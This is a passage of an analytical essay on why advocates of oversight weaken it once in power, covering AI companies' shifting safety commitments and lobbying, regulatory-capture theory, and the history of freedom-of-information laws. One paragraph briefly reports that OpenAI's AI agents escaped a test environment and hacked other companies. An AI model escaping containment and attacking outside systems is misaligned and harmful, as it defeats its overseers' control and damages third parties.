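Supporters of a rule can also discover that it works badly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules aimed mainly at the specialists can make AI less safe, while stronger rules in the right place work better. A legislator who learned this might sincerely turn against a weak rule they had championed, but we'd then expect them to back a stronger one.

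Anthropic presented its February 2026 change partly as the result of lessons learned over two years. According to the blogger TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these lessons included that the framework hadn't produced agreement about how risky particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly. These lessons don't clearly support weaker promises. If experts can't agree on how dangerous a model is, a cautious company might reasonably demand more evidence before releasing it.

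Someone who expects next year's evidence to make them less worried should be less worried already, so honest learners can't predict which way they will change their minds. Over several years, some of what a company learns should lead it to accept tighter limits on itself. If everything it learns leads it to favor looser ones, self-interest is the better explanation. If the company is learning from the evidence, people who saw the same evidence but had no stake in the outcome, such as academics, should also be persuaded.

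New information did push one company towards restraint in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, and he later said developers might have to pace their work. The pause presumably slowed OpenAI in the race, so it is better evidence of learning than a blog post about lessons would be.

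### Following the politics

A company may also change what it asks for when the government changes, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose it values a licensing agency at 10 and weaker federal standards at 6, and can push for only one. If licensing has a 30% chance of becoming law and standards have a 40% chance, their expected values are 3.0 and 2.4, so the company asks for licensing. If an election cuts those chances to 2% and 30%, the expected values fall to 0.2 and 1.8, so the company asks for standards even though it still prefers licensing.

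American companies have had plenty of reason to adjust in this way. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal in the US federal stance" on regulation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many policymakers had become more open to action. Fortune (2026) suggested that the July petition may have been vague because of the political climate, after the Trump administration had restricted several new models.

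If politics explains the reversals, companies of very different sizes should change position at about the same time, soon after the government does, whereas if power explains them, each company should change position as it grows. Politics also explains why a company would stop asking for licensing better than why it would criticize the idea. A company that still wanted licensing would have reason to stop asking for it in 2025, but less reason to call prior approval disastrous, as Altman did.

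### Whether the early support was cheap talk

A sceptic could argue that companies' early support for regulation was never sincere, so their preferences never changed. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Such a message can still be informative if the sender and the listener want some of the same things, as when a taxi passenger states their destination and has no reason to lie. But it is uninformative if everyone would send it regardless of the truth, as when job applicants say they are hard-working.

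Suppose a company privately opposes licensing. Praising it before Congress brings the company 1 unit of benefit in goodwill, while a licensing law would do it 6 units of harm. If its praise makes the law 5 percentage points more likely, the expected harm is 0.3, so the company should praise licensing anyway. If its praise makes the law 25 points more likely, the expected harm is 1.5, so it should keep quiet. The break-even point is about 17 points. Praise is therefore more informative about a company's real views when lawmakers are close to acting on it, and in May 2023 Congress was far from passing a licensing law.

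A company's behavior as a bill becomes more likely to pass may show whether its support was insincere or merely followed the politics. A company that wants the bill should push harder, while an insincere one should go quiet, ask for delays or start objecting to the drafting.

The sceptic's case is harder to judge when the original promises were vague. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about whether early safety frameworks had ever meant that a company would pause alone. If they hadn't, some apparent reversals would only be clearer statements of what companies had always intended.

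### Rivalry as an argument for fewer rules

Politicians and lobbyists often use rivalry to argue for fewer rules, although the prisoner's dilemma is an argument for a rule that binds everyone. Lawfare quotes the leader of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. He argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and being first makes a country safer despite the missing safeguards.

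Abiri's evidence that leads don't last is fairly good. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. These figures are nearly two years old, though Axios still described Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap in July 2026. They also come from a time when AI did much less of the work of improving AI, and a lead could last if AI did more of that work.

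Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow developers is weaker, because much of it comes from other industries. For example, he notes that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut firms' approval time by 40%. That scheme helped firms through an existing approval process, so we can infer little from it about adding a new one. He also admits that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing research that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

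China's rules complicate both sides of the argument. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, so American developers aren't racing against unregulated rivals. But Abiri also reports that an assessment delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months. If leads last only months, a company could lose its lead during a delay like that.

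On security, Abiri argues that a country racing without safeguards soon gives its adversaries the same dangerous capabilities, because models leak and rivals copy them. He concedes that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive advantages. His evidence doesn't rule out such advantages, so his claim that all three assumptions are false is too strong. But they are unproven, which weakens the case for removing safeguards because of them.

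His argument is stronger against a company that cites China to oppose all rules than against one that drops a single promise because of domestic rivals. A national law could solve the second company's problem, as the two-company game shows. An international agreement could do the same for foreign rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's choice as fixed.

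Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. A company that cites China to oppose national rules but never asks for an international agreement is probably using rivalry as an excuse.

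## The view that leaders want rules that burden their rivals

The simple insurance model treats oversight as a pure cost to whoever holds power. But a rule can cost a leader's rivals more than it costs the leader, and then taking the lead could make a company keener on regulation. Call the leader's gain from its rivals' burden g. With p, b and c as before, oversight is worth

(1 − p)b + p(g − c)

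If b = 4 and c = 6 as before, and g = 12, a company with a 30% chance of leading gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 from oversight, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. Support rises with power here, as it does whenever g − c is larger than b. If g is only 8, the two values are 3.4 and 2.4, so support again falls with power, although it stays positive. The argument therefore depends on how much a leader gains when its rivals have to comply.

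### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry generally acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit". The state can force people to do things and companies can't, so an industry can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought cash subsidies were usually the least attractive of these, because new companies would enter the industry to claim a share. Limits on entry prevent this. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

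Stigler's main historical case was trucking. By 1930, trucks carried about 4% of freight between American cities, and the railroads wanted to stop them taking more. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trains made longer journeys, on which trucks were weaker competitors.

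Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail journeys may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. That could explain the pattern across states, but not the rule in Texas and Louisiana, since a truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, and that companies often fail to stop costly rules they oppose. So industry has much less control over regulation than Stigler's wording suggests.

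The railroads, however, were asking for limits on somebody else. An AI developer that asks for safety rules would usually have to obey them too, so we need to explain why a company would want a rule that costs it money.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a leading company might want to raise its competitors' costs. If it tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost, it loses money until the competitor gives up, which may never happen. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor immediately has to charge more or sell less. The leading company can then raise its own prices or take some of the competitor's customers. It profits even if its own costs rise, as long as its prices rise by more.

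*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of Alcoa, the American aluminium producer. In 1914 it allegedly paid electric utilities not to supply rival aluminium makers, though it wasn't buying any electricity from those utilities.

A law can have the same effect without any such contracts. Suppose that every AI developer, whatever its size, has to run tests and file reports that cost $50 million a year. This is 0.25% of revenue for a leader that earns $20 billion, and 25% for an entrant that earns $200 million. If the entrant gives up or raises its prices, the leader may be able to raise its own prices without losing customers. A 0.25% increase would cover its costs, and a 1% increase would bring in $200 million, leaving it $150 million ahead.

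Now suppose that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The entrant pays nothing, and the leader still pays 0.25% of its revenue. A company that has just crossed the threshold bears the heaviest burden, at 10% of its revenue, while one with $2 billion pays 2.5%. The exemption protects start-ups but leaves mid-sized challengers at a disadvantage, and it gives a start-up nearing the threshold a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore prefer a low threshold to a high one. If the threshold were $10 billion, the leader might be one of only a few companies that had to pay.

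According to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, proposed alternatives to a revenue threshold include the cost of developing a model, its performance on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. A cost threshold misses capable models that are cheap to develop. A leader worried about cheap competitors would want the rules to cover them, but so would someone worried about the dangers of those models.

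Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory, because he wanted to leave start-ups and open-source projects alone. But it could still have burdened a company close behind OpenAI.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue may also exaggerate the barrier. A new developer usually pays its early bills with investors' money, and entry is already expensive. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, a $50 million compliance bill adds only 5%. Investors have more reason to worry about a licence that an agency can refuse, because they might pay for the whole model and then find that it can't be sold. So if leaders want to keep others out, we should expect them to favour licensing over reporting rules, even though licensing also gives the government power over them.

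### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely ask for a law on the grounds that it would hurt their competitors. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that they can rely on groups that support the same law for moral reasons. The title refers to laws in the American South that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported these laws and gave politicians a moral case they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited without having to say anything, because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle also describes how London's weavers sought protection in the thirteenth century and obtained a clause in Magna Carta regulating cloth woven anywhere in the realm.

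In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the leading developers. The comparison is imperfect because bootleggers ignore the law, while developers would have to obey it. An executive may also play both roles by sincerely fearing AI and liking a rule's effect on competitors.

The two groups disagree about enforcement. A bootlegger wants the shops closed but doesn't want the police to look for bootleggers. Similarly, a developer that only wants an advantage should support paperwork that is expensive for its rivals but resist giving an agency the power to stop its own releases. A sincerely worried developer has a reason to accept both.

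### What researchers have found in AI policy

The evidence that AI leaders want strict rules is fairly thin. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most experts feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening.

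In these interviews, one expert thought that developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic now have revenue run rates in the tens of billions of dollars. Another expert, a former congressional staffer, suggested a motive that has held up better, which is that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

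Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), also found more pressure against regulation than for it. In 100 news articles, they identified 249 instances of 27 tactics, such as lobbying, private meetings with officials and ignoring existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). These figures describe news coverage rather than how often companies use these tactics. The researchers also picked 25 of the articles from a collection about industry influence, and the two people who coded each article initially gave matching answers for only 21 of the 100. Still, if leading developers had been campaigning hard for strict rules, the articles should have contained some sign of it.

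*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that, across the wider industry, technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The paper still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because special interests might capture it. It expects many other groups to try to influence such a regulator, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose incomes AI threatens.

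Companies have more often tried to reshape rules that they expected to face anyway. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives California's 2018 privacy law as an example. After a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, legislators hurried to pass their own law before the vote. Some of its wording came from lobbyists and industry insiders, and this softened the requirements. The state itself estimated that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to general laws, such as those on fraud, injury and contracts.

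His example doesn't fully support his conclusion. The big technology companies didn't ask for the privacy law, and he acknowledges that it expanded users' rights despite the companies' influence. General laws also mostly work by compensating people after they have been harmed, which is little help in a catastrophe.

Leaders may also try to substitute their own standards for a law. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety language can serve this purpose. Their main example is the if-then commitment, a conditional promise found in safety frameworks. Companies present the tests behind these promises as rigorous enough to rely on, but describe the science of testing as too new for binding rules. In 2024, for instance, when California was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively,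 too early." The companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

Yew and Judge don't say that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. Their evidence is mainly public statements, which can't establish motive. Both of the companies' claims could be true, because a company can quickly replace a flawed test in its own policy, while a legislature might take years to remove one from a law. That is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but a company that also opposes a law letting outside experts choose and update the tests needs a different reason.

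There is less support for the common suspicion that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses might not need to cite much if they can make their case in private meetings, which the study couldn't observe.

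### Why a leader's motive doesn't settle a rule's merit

A rule can help a leading company and also make everyone safer, so the company's support is not enough reason to reject it. OpenAI's 2026 proposals have drawn suspicion that they would burden its rivals. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict. Because a rule can serve both, Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harms the public.

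Suppose six developers each pay the $50 million compliance cost, or $300 million a year in total. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the law is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of one by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the law also drives out a competitor and costs customers $500 million a year in higher prices, it has to cut that chance by more than 0.8 points. This calculation includes the harm to competition but not the leader's motive.

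Lawmakers can still use a leader's motive to decide what to check. If a leader supports a bill, they should look closely at its thresholds, any exemption for existing models, and whether its required tests match the leader's own. They can then fix those parts without abandoning the bill.

The table shows what each of the three views predicts for the four records. For a government, the "rivals" in the third view are opposition parties or foreign AI developers.

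| Record | View | Direction of change | Timing | Type of rule favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information laws | Power | Support falls | On taking office, or once victory looks likely; recovers if defeat looms | Wide exemptions, vetoes, fees |
| | Competition and learning | Either way, depending on how the law works | After years of use | Narrow fixes that people outside government also accept |
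| | Burdening rivals | More disclosure by opponents, less by the government | Soon after taking office | Rules that reach bodies run by opponents |
| AI companies' lobbying | Power | Support for binding rules falls | As each company pulls ahead | Voluntary schemes |
| | Competition and learning | Support for common rules holds or grows | After incidents or changes in the race; companies move together | Rules that bind every developer |
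| | Burdening rivals | Support rises | Once the company leads and can comply cheaply | Fixed costs, low thresholds, its own standards made law |
| AI companies' own safety limits | Power | Limits loosen | When the lead looks secure | Promises the company can rewrite |
| | Competition and learning | Limits loosen if rivals don't match them, tighten if dangers appear | After rivals' releases or incidents | Promises that depend on rivals doing the same |
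| | Burdening rivals | Limits hold or tighten | Before lawmakers write a standard | Detailed procedures that rivals would find costly |
| Governments' AI rules | Power | Limits on the government's own use of AI loosen | After taking office | Rules that bind companies but not the state |
| | Competition and learning | Rules loosen when foreign rivals look close, tighten after incidents | Under any party | International agreements |
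| | Burdening rivals | Rules tighten for foreign developers | When domestic companies lead | Tests and restrictions that foreign developers struggle to meet |

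## Freedom of information laws after their champions took office

Politicians usually promise freedom of information (FOI) laws while out of office, and the laws then apply to them if they win. Worthy (2022), a political scientist at Birkbeck College in London, counts around 100 such laws worldwide in *Three Harmless Words*, a history of the British FOI Act. Sweden passed the first in 1766, and the United States passed its own in 1966. No AI company has operated under its own safety promises for nearly as long, so FOI laws offer the longest record of what champions do after they gain power. Worthy sums up the usual course of these laws as "survival through dilution".

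### Labour's promises before 1997

Leaders of Britain's Labour Party were torn between openness and secrecy from the start. Ramsay MacDonald was one of a small group of radical Labour MPs who opposed the Official Secrets Act of 1911. As prime minister in 1924 he published who attended Cabinet meetings and what they discussed, but by 1929 he had dropped the practice and was complaining about leaks. In the 1930s his colleague Arthur Henderson argued against changing the Official Secrets Act, because Labour "might want to use it" in its next government. Henderson was reasoning as the expected-value model describes, and he put a high value on his chance of returning to office.

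Labour promised a freedom of information law in its October 1974 manifesto and won the election, but did not pass one during that term. Ministers thought the law would not win votes, and James Callaghan, who became prime minister in 1976, had little enthusiasm for openness. In 1977 the government asked departments to release policy papers voluntarily, but they released few.

From the 1980s, the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, tried to make the next promise harder to drop by asking opposition leaders for specific public commitments, then recording and publicising them. Between 1992 and 1997 Tony Blair repeated his commitment in at least eight major interviews. In a 1996 speech to the campaign he promised to end "obsessive and unnecessary secrecy", and joked that people expected politicians to forget such promises once they got into power.

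Labour had not thought hard about its promise of a freedom of information law. Jack Straw, who later took the law through Parliament as Home Secretary, wrote that the few words in the manifesto were about all the serious consideration the shadow cabinet had given it. The promise also suited the party because John Major's Conservative government was struggling with a run of scandals.

### How the Act shrank

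Labour won the May 1997 election by a landslide, and that December it published a plan for one of the most generous FOI laws in the world, with an enthusiastic preface by Blair. Robert Hazell, a former official who had studied FOI laws, called the plan "almost too good to be true". David Clark, the minister in charge, and Derry Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, had written it quickly to get ahead of opponents inside the government.

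In July 1998 Clark lost his job, and responsibility passed to Straw, who had opposed the plan in committee. Worthy compares the original plan with the two versions that followed, and the table gives the main differences.

| | Plan, December 1997 | Draft bill, 1999 | Bill in Parliament, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for withholding information | Substantial harm | Harm | Harm |
| Cabinet papers | Open to requests | Excluded | Excluded |
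| Veto over disclosure | None | Cabinet members and council leaders | Cabinet members only, after consulting |
| Ministers can invent new exemptions | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for answers | Not settled | 40 days | 20 days |
| Police and Parliament | Excluded | Included | Included |

The government weakened the plan on most points that affected ministers, though a cross-party group of MPs and peers reversed some of these changes. The draft bill did cover the police and Parliament, which the original plan had left out. Straw began to describe the law as a way for parents to learn about school admissions and patients to learn about hospitals, and said much less about central government.

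Straw had disliked the plan from the beginning, but Blair turned against it after supporting it. Blair wrote in his memoir that the "full folly" of the law became clear only when it was too late, but Worthy found that Blair had told Straw to cut the plan back and had even sought a blanket exemption for 10 Downing Street. The government's position therefore changed partly because a sceptic had replaced a champion and partly because Blair changed his mind.

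Gaining power doesn't neatly explain the timing. Labour gained power all at once in May 1997, yet its most radical plan came seven months later. Ministers' support weakened during 1998, after scandals over a party donation and the Millennium Dome, a costly exhibition site. Maurice Frankel, who ran the Campaign for Freedom of Information, predicted this in July 1998, writing that caution would seem more plausible "the more used to office ministers become". Ministers were learning how unpleasant scrutiny felt, which made them expect oversight to hurt them more. They couldn't have been learning that the law worked badly, because it didn't exist yet.

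The government also delayed the law by five years, until January 2005, officially to give record keepers time to prepare. But Worthy reports that Labour also expected to be out of power by then, in which case its opponents would have been the first to answer requests. This is the clearest sign in the British case that the government considered who would hold power later. However, Labour was still in office when the Act took effect, and it won again a few months later.

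### Why the Act survived

Straw considered dropping the bill. Blair was also exasperated with it but overruled him, asking how they could credibly explain abandoning "a Bill with our names on it". Few voters backed the bill and much of the press was uninterested, so dropping it would have lost the government few votes. The embarrassment of breaking a promise that journalists could quote back at him seems to have mattered more. Campaigners' work in the 1980s and 1990s had made a reversal embarrassing enough to save the law, but not the original plan.

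Blair's hostility after leaving office is harder to explain, because a politician who cared only about his own exposure should support oversight again once somebody else is in charge. Blair argued that officials would not speak frankly if their words might become public. The evidence for this "chilling effect" is thin. In 2012 a committee of MPs could not establish that it had happened, and research on central government in 2010 found isolated cases but no general trend.

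Blair may have been sincere but wrong. Worthy points out in *Why governments think that freedom of information is for nincompoops* that senior politicians see very few requests, usually the most controversial ones or those about themselves. Blair was particularly upset by a request for his guest list at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. He also wrongly said that journalists were the main users of the Act. A prime minister with such a lopsided sample will reliably overestimate the law's harm, even if his values haven't changed. This combines the power and learning explanations, because his position biases what he learns.

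Later prime ministers reacted similarly. Worthy's *Sensible reforms to FOI are possible* (The House, 2026) counts four of the last eight prime ministers as critics of the law. Liz Truss, who had faced a request about her drinks bill, said the law stopped her "kicking ideas around".

### Cameron's commission

David Cameron promised in 2010 to lead one of the most transparent governments in the world, and he published a great deal of data on spending and contracts. He had not helped pass the FOI Act, but he had championed openness in general. In July 2015 his government appointed a commission to examine whether the Act protected private discussion enough and whether it burdened public bodies too much. The Guardian had recently won a legal battle to publish Prince Charles's letters to ministers, and the ruling had cast doubt on the Cabinet's power to veto disclosures.

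Campaigners expected the commission to recommend weakening the Act, because its five members included Straw and Michael Howard, a former Conservative Home Secretary, and its terms of reference stressed the need for a "safe space" for policy discussions. But in March 2016 the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016) reported that the Act was "generally working well" and that there was no evidence for restricting the right of access. It rejected fees for requests and recommended firm deadlines for decisions that could otherwise be delayed indefinitely, as well as stronger powers to prosecute officials who destroy requested records.

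The commission had received more than 30,000 responses, about 97% of them through two organised campaigns by the pressure groups 38 Degrees and Liberty. Many of the 74 public bodies that replied favoured some restriction, such as fees or a tighter cost limit. No central government department responded, although ministers had called the review. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial*, describe the result as unexpected. Matt Hancock, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the government was "committed to supporting the Act" (*Open and transparent government*), and ministers dropped the idea of fees.

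*Britain's freedom of information laws are working well but who for*, a researcher's article in The Conversation, criticized the finding and described "Kafka-esque" obstacles to getting answers. But the government had chosen the review's members and questions, and it still didn't get the support for weakening the law that it seemed to want.

Worthy found that somebody in government or Parliament proposed weakening the UK's Freedom of Information Act roughly every 18 months to two years after 2005. Blair himself proposed a fee in 2006. Only one attempt succeeded. In 2010 Labour pushed through an exemption for communications with the monarch and the heir to the throne, with little publicity. Over the same period governments extended the Act to academy schools, the university admissions service and Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, so on paper it covers more bodies than it did when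 it took effect.

### Weaker without an amendment

The answers people receive under the law have worsened much more than its text has. Trendall (2023) reports in *Government full FoI responses fall below 40% for first time* that central government bodies granted two-thirds of requests in full in 2005. Democracy for Sale's *Government transparency hits new record low* (2025) and openDemocracy's *Access Denied* (2021) give figures for other years, all from official statistics.

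| Year | Requests granted in full |
|---|---|
| 2005 | about 67% |
| 2010 | 57% |
| 2014 | 50% |
| 2020 | 41% |
| 2022 | 39% |
| 2023 | 34% |
| 2024 | 29% |

The last few figures exaggerate the decline. In February 2021 the Ministry of Defence began moving millions of service records to the National Archives, and requests to the archives rose sharply. In 2024 the archives granted only 11% of requests in full and failed to answer 70%. But the overall share granted in full had already fallen by about 26 percentage points before the transfer began, so the archives can't explain most of the change. According to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), the overall share recovered to 37% in the first quarter of 2026, from 28% a year earlier.

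The decline barely depended on who was in office. It averaged about two points a year under Labour from 2005 to 2010, and about one and a half under Conservative-led governments over the next ten years. If champions' attitudes drove the refusals, we would expect the trend to change with the government, and there is no obvious change. Officials may have learned how to use the exemptions. Requests may also have become harder, because people have less need to request information that governments now publish. The figures can't separate these causes.

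Other evidence does suggest that departments resist disclosure. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, found that departments at least partly overturn 28% of the refusals they are asked to reconsider. He blames the incentives of officials, who can get into trouble for releasing something sensitive but rarely for withholding something they should have released. openDemocracy's *Government secrecy still rife as departments consistently breach FOI deadlines* analysed 6,000 rulings by the regulator from 2021 to 2023 and found that almost a quarter concerned missed deadlines. Departments also spent at least £937,000 fighting disclosure in tribunal cases listed in 2023, according to Democracy for Sale's *Government spent over £1m on court cases to keep information secret*.

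The requester's identity can also matter, although under the rules it shouldn't. Relight My FOIA's *The hunt for the missing FOI “centre of excellence”* (2026), by a Times journalist, describes how a Cabinet Office unit known as the Clearing House sent departments lists of journalists' requests.

Ministers can use these methods without holding a vote in Parliament or breaking a manifesto pledge, and can deny doing so deliberately. Delay can have much the same effect as a refusal, because a document released after the public has moved on causes little embarrassment. Miller (2026) reported in *Freedom of Information in the news* that a researcher waited 494 days for guidance that restricted officials from speaking at public events. The regulator eventually ruled that the government's reason for refusing was wrong.

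Scotland, which has its own law, shows that decline isn't inevitable. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026) reports a record 111,241 requests in 2025–26, with 85% of requesters getting at least part of the information where the public body held it. The 85% includes partial answers, so it isn't comparable with the British shares above. Appeals to the commissioner rose 83% in a year, and he warned that he couldn't supervise the system properly without more money.

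### Labour in office again

Before the 2024 election, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, promised to end "the outrageous way government departments refuse freedom of information requests". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials in his government were considering a lower cost limit, which would let the government refuse more requests (mySociety (2026)). Departments can currently refuse requests that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, and other public bodies can refuse those that would take more than 18 hours. Central government was already refusing about 15% of answerable requests because of cost in early 2026. In 2011 a Conservative-led government promised to raise the limit, according to the Open Government Partnership's *New, Higher Cost Cap for FOI*.

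Ministers had a reason that didn't exist when Starmer made his promise, because requests to departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545. Rosenbaum thinks AI chatbots are probably part of the cause, because they suggest making requests and offer to write them. The press and campaigners objected strongly. mySociety's *The growing case to protect FOI* (2026) argued that publishing more information in advance would reduce requests without making anything secret. In April a minister told Parliament that the government was "committed" to FOI and that Parliament would scrutinise any changes (Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information* (2026)). The limits were still 24 and 18 hours in late October, when Miller reported that a parliamentary group wanted the government to lift the limit instead.

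Miller reported in December 2026 that Labour had opened a consultation on abolishing the code that makes English councils publish their senior salaries and spending over £500. Ministers argued that people could still get this information through FOI requests, but that would add to the workload they complain about. If Labour mainly wanted to manage the volume of requests, it could publish more. The consultation runs until February 2027, so the reversal is incomplete, but the two proposals together look more like a retreat from openness than a reform of it.

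They also count against the view that governments want openness mainly for their opponents, because Labour's opponents run many of the councils that would publish less.

The Ministry of Justice listed a June 2025 meeting between Blair and the justice secretary as official business. After Democracy for Sale requested details, the ministry said the meeting was party-political and that it held no record of it. The entry later disappeared from the public register.

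### Reversals and changes of government elsewhere

In British Columbia, the New Democrats spent 16 years in opposition calling for stronger access to information, and in 2017 their new government told the responsible minister to improve it. *NDP Government Backs Off Pledge to Cut Government Secrecy* (MacLeod, 2020) reports that the instruction was missing from the next minister's mandate letter in 2020. Premier John Horgan complained that political parties were making requests for political benefit, but conceded, "I was a beneficiary of that as an opposition member." The following year his government introduced a $10 application fee, reversing the party's earlier position under the same leader.

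Australia's Labor Party also turned from strengthening freedom of information law to trying to restrict it. A Labor government strengthened the national law in 2010 and created an independent information commissioner's office. The next government, a conservative coalition, tried to abolish that office, and Bannister described it as still in limbo in 2016 because the changes had stalled in the Senate. As opposition leader in 2019, Anthony Albanese called for a "culture of disclosure". In September 2025 his government introduced a bill that would allow application fees, ban anonymous requests, let agencies refuse requests needing more than 40 hours' work, and widen the exemption for Cabinet documents. By the end of that year the conservatives and the Greens opposed the bill, and together they could block it in the Senate.

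In Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, weakened the version of the information law that it had itself passed in 2011. In April 2013 its government presented an open-government plan in London, and a week later its MPs filed an amendment letting public bodies refuse requests they considered "excessive", without defining the word. Open Government Partnership's *While joining the OGP, Hungary weakens its FOI legislation, despite NGO pressure* reports that the MPs filed the amendment on a Sunday and passed it on the Tuesday. The change also applied to requests already under way. Campaigners suspected that the government wanted to hide details of a controversial tender for tobacco shops, though the timing alone can't prove it.

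Ontario's government also changed its law retroactively in 2026 to exempt ministers' records. Miller reports that one department used the change to refuse 48 requests in just under two months.

Barack Obama is a less clear example of a reversal. He took office in 2009 promising transparency, and by 2013 his administration had prosecuted more leakers than all earlier administrations combined. But leak prosecutions punish officials who disclose secrets without permission, while FOI rules decide what the public may ask for. Somebody could support strict rules on leaks and generous rules on FOI requests.

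In Ireland, India and Mexico, governments weakened freedom of information laws that their opponents had passed. A coalition that included Fine Gael and Labour passed Ireland's law in 1997. In 2003 a government led by their rival Fianna Fáil introduced a €15 fee for requests for anything other than the requester's own records, and a €150 fee for appeals to the information commissioner. A year later, the commissioner reported that total requests had fallen by more than half and requests for non-personal information by about three-quarters. The refusal rate didn't reflect this effect because the fees deterred people from making requests at all.

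Fine Gael and Labour returned to office in 2011 having promised to restore Ireland's freedom of information law. In 2013 the responsible minister, Labour's Brendan Howlin, proposed charging separately for each question in a long request, but he dropped the plan after an outcry. In 2014 the government restored the law, abolishing the €15 fee, cutting the appeal fee to €50 and extending the law to far more public bodies. Requests rose by more than a third the following year. Ireland is the best example of champions keeping their promise after taking power, and these parties had spent years in opposition under the weaker law.

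A Congress-led government passed India's Right to Information Act in 2005. The next year it tried to keep officials' notes on files secret, but dropped the plan after protests. The larger changes came under Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party. In 2019 it gave the government the power to set the pay and terms of information commissioners, who previously had fixed five-year terms. Its 2023 data protection law replaced a limited exemption for personal information with a near-blanket one, which took effect in November 2025. Officials can still release such information where the public interest outweighs the harm, but they can now refuse requests much more easily, for instance when somebody asks which officials approved a payment.

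Mexico went furthest by abolishing its information institute, INAI. A 2014 reform had given INAI constitutional autonomy and the power to overrule government refusals to release records. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose Morena party registered after the reform, later that year, became president in 2018 and attacked the institute as an expensive bureaucracy. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, won about 60% of the vote in 2024, and that December her coalition amended the constitution to abolish it. INAI closed in March 2025, and a body inside a government ministry took over. Mexicans can still request records, but the government now judges appeals against its own refusals.

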